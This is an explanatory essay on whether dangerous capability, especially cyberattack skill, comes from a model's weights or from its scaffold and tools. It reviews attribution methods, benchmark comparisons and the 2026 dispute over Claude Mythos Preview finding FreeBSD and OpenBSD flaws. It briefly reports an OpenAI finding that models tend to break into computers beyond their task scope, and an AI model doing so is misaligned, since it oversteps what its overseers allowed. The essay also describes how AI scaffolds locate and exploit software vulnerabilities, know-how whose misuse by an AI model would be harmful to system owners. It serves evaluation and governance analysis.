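# Attributing dangerous capability to an AI model or to the whole system with its tools

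## Models, systems and where a capability comes from

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers create current models by training a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, on enormous numbers of examples, rather than by writing the model's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts the strength of each connection to improve the outputs. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they are stored in a file that can be copied, stolen or published. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

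Most people use a model only as part of a system, meaning the model together with the software, tools, safeguards and interface around it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

The distinction matters for safety because the surrounding software can add to what a model can do. A dangerous capability is the ability to cause severe harm, or to materially help cause it, such as through a major cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model that cannot break into a network when someone types questions to it may succeed once an engineer connects it to scanning software, lets it run for hours and steers it with a well-built control program. It is then unclear whether to attribute the danger to the model's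 weights or to the whole system. The answer affects what a safety test's results apply to, which company a regulator should approach and who pays after an attack.

The terms "AI model" and "AI system" have no settled definitions. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of them vague about where one ends and the other begins. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (mainly the weights) and an architecture, the layout of the network. A system is that model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a company that writes new instructions for a model or connects it to a database has built a new system around an unchanged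 model.

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A model with a search engine and the same model without one are working in different conditions, so a statement that a model "can" do something is incomplete unless it specifies those conditions.

### One task, step by step

The software that connects a model to the world is called a scaffold or a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares it to the tack on a draught horse, where the horse has the strength and the straps tie it to the cart, steer it and stop it bolting. A tool is anything outside the weights that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a security scanner or a program for designing proteins. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model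 plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works internally. The agent runs on the user's own machine. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold first assembles the prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

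The model sends back a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The request is only text, and nothing has touched the file yet. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The prompt now includes the contents of the file, and the model produces the next request, perhaps to write the diagram. This loop may repeat hundreds of times, and it stops when the model's reply contains only a message to the user and no tool request.

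In this job the model chose the commands and composed the diagram, and the shell read and wrote the files. The scaffold, whose part is easier to overlook, carried the messages, kept the record and enforced the permissions. It also replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model to process at once, so at every step the scaffold determines what information the model receives.

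NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by whether they help a model perceive (internet search, databases), reason (calculators, simulations) or act (running code, moving a robot arm, making phone calls). A better model might do a calculator's work itself, but it would still need a phone line to make calls, however it was trained.

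The scaffold can greatly affect how well a model performs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 mobile-software tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one coding scaffold and 12% (six tasks) in another, though the comparison did not control for computing power. The paper also includes a better-controlled comparison, with the model and tasks held fixed, in which a single package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 on 169 software-repair tasks.

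Scaffolds can also reduce danger. Gertler and colleagues report a preliminary finding from OpenAI about its models' tendency to break into computers outside the scope of their task. The measured tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the scaffold and instructions of a released product instead of a research set-up. This figure is OpenAI's own, comes from one evaluation, and measures what the models tend to do rather than what they can do.

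### Elicited and tool-supplied capability

When a model does better in a new system, the improvement can have two quite different origins.

An elicited capability is one that is already in a model's weights and that a particular prompt brings out. For example, suppose someone shows a model forty lines of login code, asks for a one-word verdict of safe or unsafe, and gets the answer "safe". The same person then asks the model to go through the code line by line and write down what an attacker could type into each field. This time the model points out that the code puts whatever a visitor enters as a password straight into a database command, which is a classic flaw. The model learned nothing new about databases between the two prompts, so the knowledge it used the second time was already in its weights.

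Suppose a program unlocks only when given a twenty-digit number that satisfies a dozen equations. A model tries to find the number by writing out its reasoning and fails. It then passes the equations to a constraint solver, a conventional program that searches systematically for values meeting every condition, and the solver returns the number in seconds. If the model could not have carried out the search itself, however the prompt was worded, the capability is tool-supplied.

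A rough test that follows from the two cases is to remove the tool and try every prompt the tester can think of. If the ability still appears, it did not come from the tool. Failure to find it is weaker evidence that the tool was the source, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has tried. This is a persistent problem in testing models for dangerous abilities.

The question of where a capability comes from arises even within a model's weights. There is some reason to expect a lot of hidden ability. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites recent work finding that models already have strong capabilities after the first, broad stage of training, and that later training adds little. Bengio and colleagues, however, observe that recent improvements have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing at the time of use. The two are compatible if much of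 that later training draws out abilities the model already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a formal way to tell whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, surfaces a latent ability or teaches a new one.

In most real cases, the capability comes partly from the model and partly from its tools. Even in the solver example, the model had to read the locked program, notice that a solver would help and write the equations in the solver's notation. A model that couldn't read the program's code would have given the solver nothing to solve. The same is true of search engines. The page with the answer is outside the weights, but finding it may take a technical term that only a knowledgeable model would think to type, and using it takes a model that can understand the page.

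Training makes it even harder to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. Anthropic publishes standard tool formats for common operations such as running shell commands and editing files. It has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful examples using these formats, and Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Part of the skill of using the shell is therefore in the weights. Removing the shell also leaves that skill unused, so an experimenter cannot tell from the drop in score how much is due to the tool and how much to the model. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with scaffolds. Their definition of a scaffold excludes the weights, but developers train models with particular scaffolds, so the boundary "is not always sharp".

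The model and the scaffold can also compensate for each other. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) breaks an agent's performance into six factors and identifies the model's reasoning and the context supplied by the scaffold as the two hardest to separate. The same success may come from a stronger model working with a messy prompt or a weaker model given a tidy one.

### Gains that do not come from the base model

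*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the name "non-model gains" to everything that improves capability without a better base model. It distinguishes three that already matter.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which the model writes many candidate solutions and repeatedly merges them into better ones. The technique used no outside source of knowledge, so the gain looks like elicitation. The gain also narrows the gap between the leading models and the weaker ones that anybody can download.

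A systems gain is an improvement that comes from what engineers build around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Its capability was partly elicited from the model and partly supplied by the tools, since the debugger shows what a program does when it runs, but the model has to guess where to look. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, because the base model hasn't improved. This stretches the label "non-model", since fine-tuning changes the weights and so, strictly, produces a modified model.

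Asset gain arises when someone combines a model with a restricted resource that the model's developer and testers never had. The paper's hypothetical examples are classified weaponisation protocols and a sophisticated cyber range (a network for practising attacks) that only a government can use. Asset gain is the clearest case of a capability that comes from outside the model's weights, but according to the paper, secrecy makes the size of such gains very hard to estimate.

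Gains from scaffolding and from extra computing usually come together. A security agent outperforms its base model partly because its scaffold helps it recognise vulnerabilities and partly because it has the computing budget to test many attacks. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model given one prompt worked alone for 20 minutes, at a cost of $9, and produced a broken computer game. With a fuller scaffold and several cooperating agents, it took 6 hours and $200 to produce a working game. The comparison does not separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the extra running time.

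One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other well-known agents ran on models at or near the frontier, and the same scaffold around a weak model might have found nothing. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, and argue for supplementing the governance of models rather than replacing it. They reply that gains from outside the model let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the best model. That seems right, but it doesn't answer an objection about the highest level. They also remark, perhaps more tellingly, that complex scaffolds can yield increasing returns when the underlying model is strong. If so, how much a scaffold adds can only be measured relative to a particular model.

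### Four parties to one agent

Products of this kind often combine parts from several makers. OpenAI makes Codex CLI, but Bolin explains that users can connect it to any model service that follows the same interface, and can add tools from elsewhere. Those tools run outside the sandbox that Codex puts around its own shell, and have to enforce their own guardrails.

A simplified case shows the difficulty. Company A trains a model and sells access to it. Company B builds a security agent on A's model by writing the scaffold and instructions, without changing the weights. Company C supplies a tool that scans a network and lists possible weaknesses. Customer D runs the finished agent on its own network or someone else's.

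Suppose A's model, tested alone, can explain how break-ins work but cannot carry one out. C's scanner lists a thousand possible weaknesses but gives no plan for using them, as it did before language models existed. B's scaffold does nothing without a model. Together they form an agent that scans the network, picks three minor weaknesses that combine into a serious one, and gets in. If only the assembled agent is dangerous, whose capability is it?

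At least one court has had to choose between the makers of a model and of an application. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It did not fault the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the behaviour. However, a prompt can draw out only what is in some sense already in the model, and in the example A put it there. B can make that argument against A. A can answer that its model never got into a network until B and C gave it the means, C can add that security teams have used its scanner for years without incident, and all three can point out that D started the system.

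## Dividing a result between the model and its tools

Evaluators could settle the argument between companies A, B, C and D by testing the parts separately and together and crediting each part with what it adds, provided that amount is the same whatever the part is combined with. For models and scaffolds it often isn't, and the same test results then support several ways of dividing the credit.

### A worked example

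Suppose an evaluator gives a weak model and a strong model many small programs and asks for an input that breaks into each one. Without a scaffold, a model can only read the code and write an answer. The scaffold also lets it run the program, see what happens and try again. The success rates below are invented.

| | No scaffold | With scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
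| Strong model | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Gain from better model | 8 points | 50 points | |

The scaffold adds 28 percentage points to the weak model (30 − 2) and 70 to the strong one (80 − 10). Moving from the weak model to the strong one adds 8 points without the scaffold and 50 with it. The scaffold's two gains differ by 42 points, and so do the model's. Statisticians call this difference the interaction, the part of the result that neither improvement produces alone.

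The success rate rises by 78 points from the weak model alone to the strong model with the scaffold. Switching to the strong model without the scaffold adds 8 points, and giving the weak model the scaffold adds 28. The remaining 42 points come from the interaction between the two improvements. The strong model's developer can say that its model added 8 points and the scaffold added the other 70. The scaffold's maker can say that the scaffold added 28 points to the weak model and the strong model added the other 50. Both are correct, but they add the improvements in a different order and count the interaction as part of whichever comes second.

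The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, averages what each part adds over the possible orders of adding them. The model adds 8 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 29. The scaffold adds 28 or 70, so its share is 49, and the two shares sum to 78. With only two parts, this splits the 42-point interaction equally, 21 points to each. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that parts which contribute equally get equal shares. These conditions are reasonable, but they are a convention about fairness, and nothing in the test shows that half of the 42 points came from the model.

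Researchers also use other conventions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a "harness share" that counts the whole interaction towards the scaffold. It measures variation in squared deviations from the average score instead of points. By this measure, the scaffold accounts for 77% of the variation in the invented table. Counting the interaction towards the model instead would lower the figure to 65%.

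The split also depends on the starting point. The 78 points are measured from the weak model, so "the model's share" means the share due to upgrading the model. An evaluator could instead start with neither a model nor a scaffold. A scaffold with no model scores zero, the strong model alone scores 10%, and the two together score 80%. The Shapley shares are then 45 points for the model and 35 for the scaffold, so the model now gets most of the credit even though the test results are the same.

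The split also depends on how many parts the evaluator counts. Suppose the scaffold consists of B's control program and C's scanner, and neither does anything without the other. Starting again from the weak model, the Shapley rule gives B and C 28 points each and the model 22, down from 29 when B and C counted as one. A model developer could therefore reduce its share of the blame just by listing the tools separately.

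A regulator may care less about how to divide credit than about whether the success rate crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 25%, each model crosses it only with the scaffold, so the scaffold seems responsible. If the threshold is 50%, only the strong model with the scaffold crosses it, and if the scaffold has been freely available for a year, the release of the strong model took the success rate over the threshold. The regulator would go to the scaffold's maker in the first case and probably to the model developer in the second, even though the four success rates are the same in both.

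### Converting a scaffold into training compute

Points on one test are hard to compare with points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would have to rise to improve performance as much as an enhancement does. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

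Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, so they could often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers had fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it outscored GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests the tools were therefore worth a factor of more than 20. These are some of the paper's other estimates, which are now mainly of historical interest:

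| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser to answer questions (WebGPT) | more than 13 | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold for coding (LATS) | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | more than 26 | 200 times |

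Most of the enhancements in the survey scored above 5. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but some made the model far more expensive to run (see the table).

Davidson and colleagues remark that some of the larger factors seem implausibly high. For one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting, an extrapolation gave a factor of 1.2 million on a mathematics test. A huge factor may only mean that extra training does little to improve scores on that test.

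For agent scaffolds, the measure can be impossible to apply. Suppose the strong model in the invented example took ten times as much compute to train as the weak one. The weak model with the scaffold (30%) beats the strong model without it (10%), so the scaffold is worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute. An exact figure would require a model that scores 30% without the scaffold. Such a model might exist, because a model can attempt these tasks just by reading code. But no model, however large, can run commands on a live network without software to send them, so the scaffold's value for that task can't be expressed as an increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues call it "not appropriate" to compare a small agent with a larger raw model in such cases, and suggest comparing two agent designs instead.

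The definition is also ambiguous, because the gain could equally be defined as the training compute that a developer saves by using the enhancement to reach the same performance. The two definitions give different numbers if the enhancement helps large models more or less than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as the saving and lets the factor vary with the amount of compute, but it applies this to training methods, such as new network architectures, and not to scaffolds. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a more recent example of the effect, in which OpenAI's o3 scores significantly higher with tools than without them on identical training compute, but it does not give a factor.

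### The same model in different scaffolds

The interaction is slightly larger in a real case than in the invented example. The case involves CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many models and scaffolds through the same tests, had been using its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In December 2025 the team checked the researcher Nicholas Carlini's results with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reported them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

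| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model lowers the score by 9 points, and so does changing only the scaffold. Changing both raises it by 27. The interaction, which is the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects, is more than 44 points. The Shapley rule assigns about 13 points each to the model and the scaffold, although neither change raised the score without the other.

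The test has only 45 tasks, and the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists one run of each combination. A loss of 9 points is four tasks, which could be chance. The 36-point gap between Opus 4.5's two scores is sixteen tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. The better result didn't come from spending more, since the run in Claude Code cost $87 and the one in CORE-Agent cost $169. The team later raised the 78% to 95% by correcting grading errors by hand, but the fair comparison with 42% is the uncorrected score. The team was unsure what caused the gap. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, in which case part of the apparent scaffold gain comes from the model's weights. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

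*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the leaderboard's main paper, shows similar patterns on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests. Of two scaffolds for using websites, Claude models did better with BrowserUse and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. The researchers also compared a general-purpose scaffold they had built with scaffolds designed for particular tests. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a set of software-repair tasks, though it usually cost more.

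If models do well in different scaffolds, it is hard to say which model is better. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) used the leaderboard's data, by then nearly 30,000 runs, to estimate whether the leaderboard's rankings would hold up under other tasks and scaffolds. They measured reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the relevant variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the systems or models being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, depending on the test, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models.

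More tasks would hardly help. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

M / (M + I/s),

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, I is the variance due to the interaction between models and scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed two thirds, whatever the number of tasks. Six of the leaderboard's nine tests had only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. A low figure doesn't always mean that the scaffold matters a great deal, however. M is also small when the models are simply close in ability.

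Other comparisons find little difference between scaffolds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop, much like the one in OpenAI's Codex. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before each step. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests sceptics' suspicion that heavily engineered commercial coding agents would do much better than METR's scaffolds, and finds no statistically significant difference. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

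The commercial agents were at some disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR also worried that the limit on how much text the model could process and produce in Claude Code was too low, but quadrupling it barely changed the result.

Many reports of large scaffold effects also skip the basic control of running the same model and scaffold twice. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model (29.4). But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how well each scaffold was connected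 to the test.

Liu and Han tested seven models in three scaffolds on software-repair tasks, without internet access, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same combination. Changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers the model little beyond a command line, and 38 in a third scaffold, OpenCode. The scaffold did change the cost, by a factor of three to four for one model.

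Some pairings of model and scaffold did show real effects. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A scaffold's effect on one model should not be treated as a property of the scaffold.

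The findings of METR and of Liu and Han are more consistent with the invented example than they might seem. METR and Liu and Han compared competent scaffolds, all of which let the model run commands, read the output and try again, while the invented example compares having that ability with not having it. A small difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent is not evidence that a model could do the same work without a scaffold.

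### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Which model the scaffold helps more depends partly on the units. In the invented example, it adds more percentage points to the strong model's success rate (70 against 28), but it multiplies the weak model's rate by more (15 against 8). Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a model that already solves 90% of the tasks can gain at most 10 points from any scaffold, and some shrinkage in the gain is bound to appear as models improve.

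For software repair, the gains from more elaborate scaffolds do seem to be shrinking. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such scaffolds with a baseline, mini-SWE-agent. On a public leaderboard, OpenHands was 13.6 points ahead of the baseline with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points ahead with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. In the paper's own experiments on a harder set of repairs, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. In the DeepSeek family, by contrast, OpenCode did little for the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to the latest (34.3% against 33.7%).

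The pattern reversed on the more open-ended task of writing a whole program from scratch, where only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with the baseline scaffold and 51.7 with OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, which strong models can manage without help, and that developers may have trained their models on this kind of task. They also added parts to the baseline scaffold one at a time and found that more scaffolding was not always better. Specialised helper agents raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, while a component that compressed the record of earlier work lowered it by 4.9, probably because it discarded details the model needed later.

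*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that developers now train models so heavily inside coding-agent loops that the models have absorbed routines a specialised scaffold used to supply. Consistent with this, *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher average scores varied less across seven scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). If the hypothesis is right, an ability that an evaluator correctly credits to the scaffold this year may be in the weights of next year's model.

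Training cannot always teach a model to do alone what a scaffold makes possible. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate other models working inside scaffolds. Trained models of the same size as the ones they imitated never quite caught up, but larger models, or models allowed longer reasoning, could narrow or close the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for this limit. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a model limited to short reasoning cannot reproduce some of the searches that a scaffold can carry out.

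Scaffolding still helps some recent models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) made one small change to the instructions of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Average scores rose in all four set-ups of a test based on unfamiliar puzzles and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze test. They changed little on command-line tasks. The agent also used more computing power, and the paper does not establish whether the gain came from the extra computing power or from better use of the information and tools the agent already had.

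These results suggest that a scaffold often helps moderately capable models most, because weaker models cannot use it and those that can already do the task hardly need it. On harder tasks, the models that benefit most are stronger. This would fit both the increasing returns that Goemans and colleagues see in some complex scaffolds and the diminishing returns they expect from basic aids. However, most of the evidence comes from coding and mainly concerns scaffolds that organise the model's work. Tools that no training can replace, like the phone line mentioned earlier, need not lose their value as models improve.

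## What the model and the scaffold each add to cyberattack capability

In April 2026, security companies began a public dispute over how much of an AI system's hacking ability comes from its model. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and withheld it from general release largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix important software before other models caught up. This policy makes most sense if the skill comes from the model. If an ordinary model in a good scaffold could do the same work, attackers could build the scaffold, and withholding Mythos would protect very little.

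A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. They describe their scaffold as simple. It starts Claude Code in an isolated environment containing the program being tested and its source code, with a one-paragraph prompt that amounts to asking it to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check and writes a report. To divide the work among agents, Claude first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. The scaffold then gives each agent a different file, starting with the highest-rated, and a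 final agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and important.

Two of the finds became central to the dispute. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, where code that handles network requests copies data without properly checking its length. Mythos also built an exploit for it that gives an outsider complete control of the machine. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an outsider crash the machine. This flaw is much subtler because it depends on several conditions at once, including a comparison that gives the wrong answer when two numbers are extremely far apart. Anthropic found it during about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

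### AISLE's test with isolated code

AISLE, a startup in Prague, sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities and can use models from several makers. Its founder, Fort, replied within two days in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". Each company's conclusion suits its business, since Anthropic sells access to models and AISLE sells the system around them.

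Fort cut out the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, added a note on where its input comes from, and gave it to eight models, most of them small and cheap. Each model answered a single question without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. With the OpenBSD function, only the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

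A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when shown the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort tested seven of the models on both versions, usually three times each. Every model found the flaw in every run on the original code. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, and five of the seven gave a false alarm in most or all of their runs.

The follow-up weakens the first result, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. The models did more than that, since they named the right flaw and mostly calculated correctly how much space the data could overrun. But several evidently could not tell whether a safety check was present. Fort took the false alarms as further support for AISLE's position, since something around the model has to catch them. He also called the results an upper bound on what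 the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

Fort's most useful observation may be that "AI hacking" is several jobs. Attackers and defenders both have to scan a large body of code for parts worth examining, detect flaws in them, and triage the findings, which means separating real and serious flaws from false alarms. Defenders then write a fix, while attackers build an exploit. The model may matter much more for some of these jobs than for others.

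### Whether isolating the code was the decisive step

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much it helps to isolate the flawed function. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five models other than Mythos the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the function, eight times each and without AISLE's hints. The table counts the FreeBSD runs in which a model named the right function as its main finding and explained a particular part of the flaw's mechanism.

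| | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Gemini recognised the kind of flaw in all eight function-only runs but missed the required detail. Semgrep's counts for the fifth model, DeepSeek R1, are inconsistent, though the model clearly did worse than most of the others. Semgrep concluded that no model finds these flaws without "extremely revealing hints". For FreeBSD, that conclusion is more negative than Semgrep's own data support, unless choosing the function for the model counts as such a hint.

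Models shown only the right OpenBSD function failed to notice the problem with numbers that are very far apart in 36 of 40 runs. AISLE's prompt had told its models to consider such numbers, so it supplied part of the analysis as well as the location. Even with that hint, only one model in eight completed the chain.

These models may still be able to find the flaws in a whole file, despite failing in Semgrep's attempts. Eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic's method relies on running many agents, most of which find nothing important.

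In AISLE's first test, Fort knew which function to isolate because Anthropic had published what Mythos found. He defends this by arguing that a good scaffold narrows the search anyway. He is at least partly right, because a simple program can divide a codebase into pieces and submit every one. Vidoc Security, another vendor, tried to replicate Mythos's findings using a standard workflow that splits files into chunks. It concluded that public models already have the capabilities Anthropic describes.

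Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that AISLE built next, which does not need anyone to pick out a function for it to examine. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, uses the briefing and some worked examples to look for flaws, and reviews its findings over several rounds. It can search the rest of the codebase but cannot run any code. Given the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's range, found the flaw in two of three runs, and the full GPT-5.4 found it in all three. In Semgrep's test, which gave GPT-5.4 the whole file and a plain prompt, it had succeeded in two of eight attempts. The runs are few and the two companies scored them differently, but the comparison suggests that for this flaw a cheap scaffold can replace AISLE's earlier step of isolating the function by hand.

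That test used a file already known to be vulnerable, but Fort also scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. The scan produced hundreds of findings, and AISLE closely reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real and previously unreported, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team had not yet determined. Cheap models can therefore find new flaws in heavily examined software. However, Fort doesn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way, and he reports that AISLE had earlier found some vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that none of the models could detect.

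Isolation was thus decisive for the simpler flaw but left most of the difficulty of finding the subtler one. The evidence on scanning favours AISLE, because even in Anthropic's set-up the scaffold sends an agent to each file, although the model decides the order.

### Detection by different models in the same scaffold

A fairer test of the models' own contribution keeps the scaffold fixed. XBOW, a company that tests customers' websites by running automated attacks on them, had early access to Mythos and ran it inside its own agents. The agents had 80 actions to find a vulnerability in a website and prove that it worked. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the site's source code. The difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 was smaller.

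XBOW also found that taking away the agents' access to the running website hurt performance more than taking away the source code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. XBOW has a commercial interest in this result because its business is attacking running sites, but the result comes from a direct comparison. Mythos's performance fell less without the website than other models' did. Ziegler also found that a cheaper model given more time could often do better than Mythos at the same cost.

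Counts of vulnerabilities in real software are much harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI points out that increases like this might come from a sharp rise in spending, since Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as many runs.

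Fort, in *Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, written after US export controls had interrupted access to Mythos, claims that AISLE matches Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. He counts three published FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic, and five for AISLE against one for Anthropic in the April 2026 release of OpenSSL. These are independently confirmed flaws in difficult targets, which is more than most vendors can offer. But here too, the counts depend on where each company looked, for how long and in what order, so they don't measure how good either company's model or scaffold is.

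Mythos is also not the best at detecting every type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 at finding a common type of access-control mistake. That ranking also has problems, because Mythos was running in an Anthropic product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep graded it differently from the other models.

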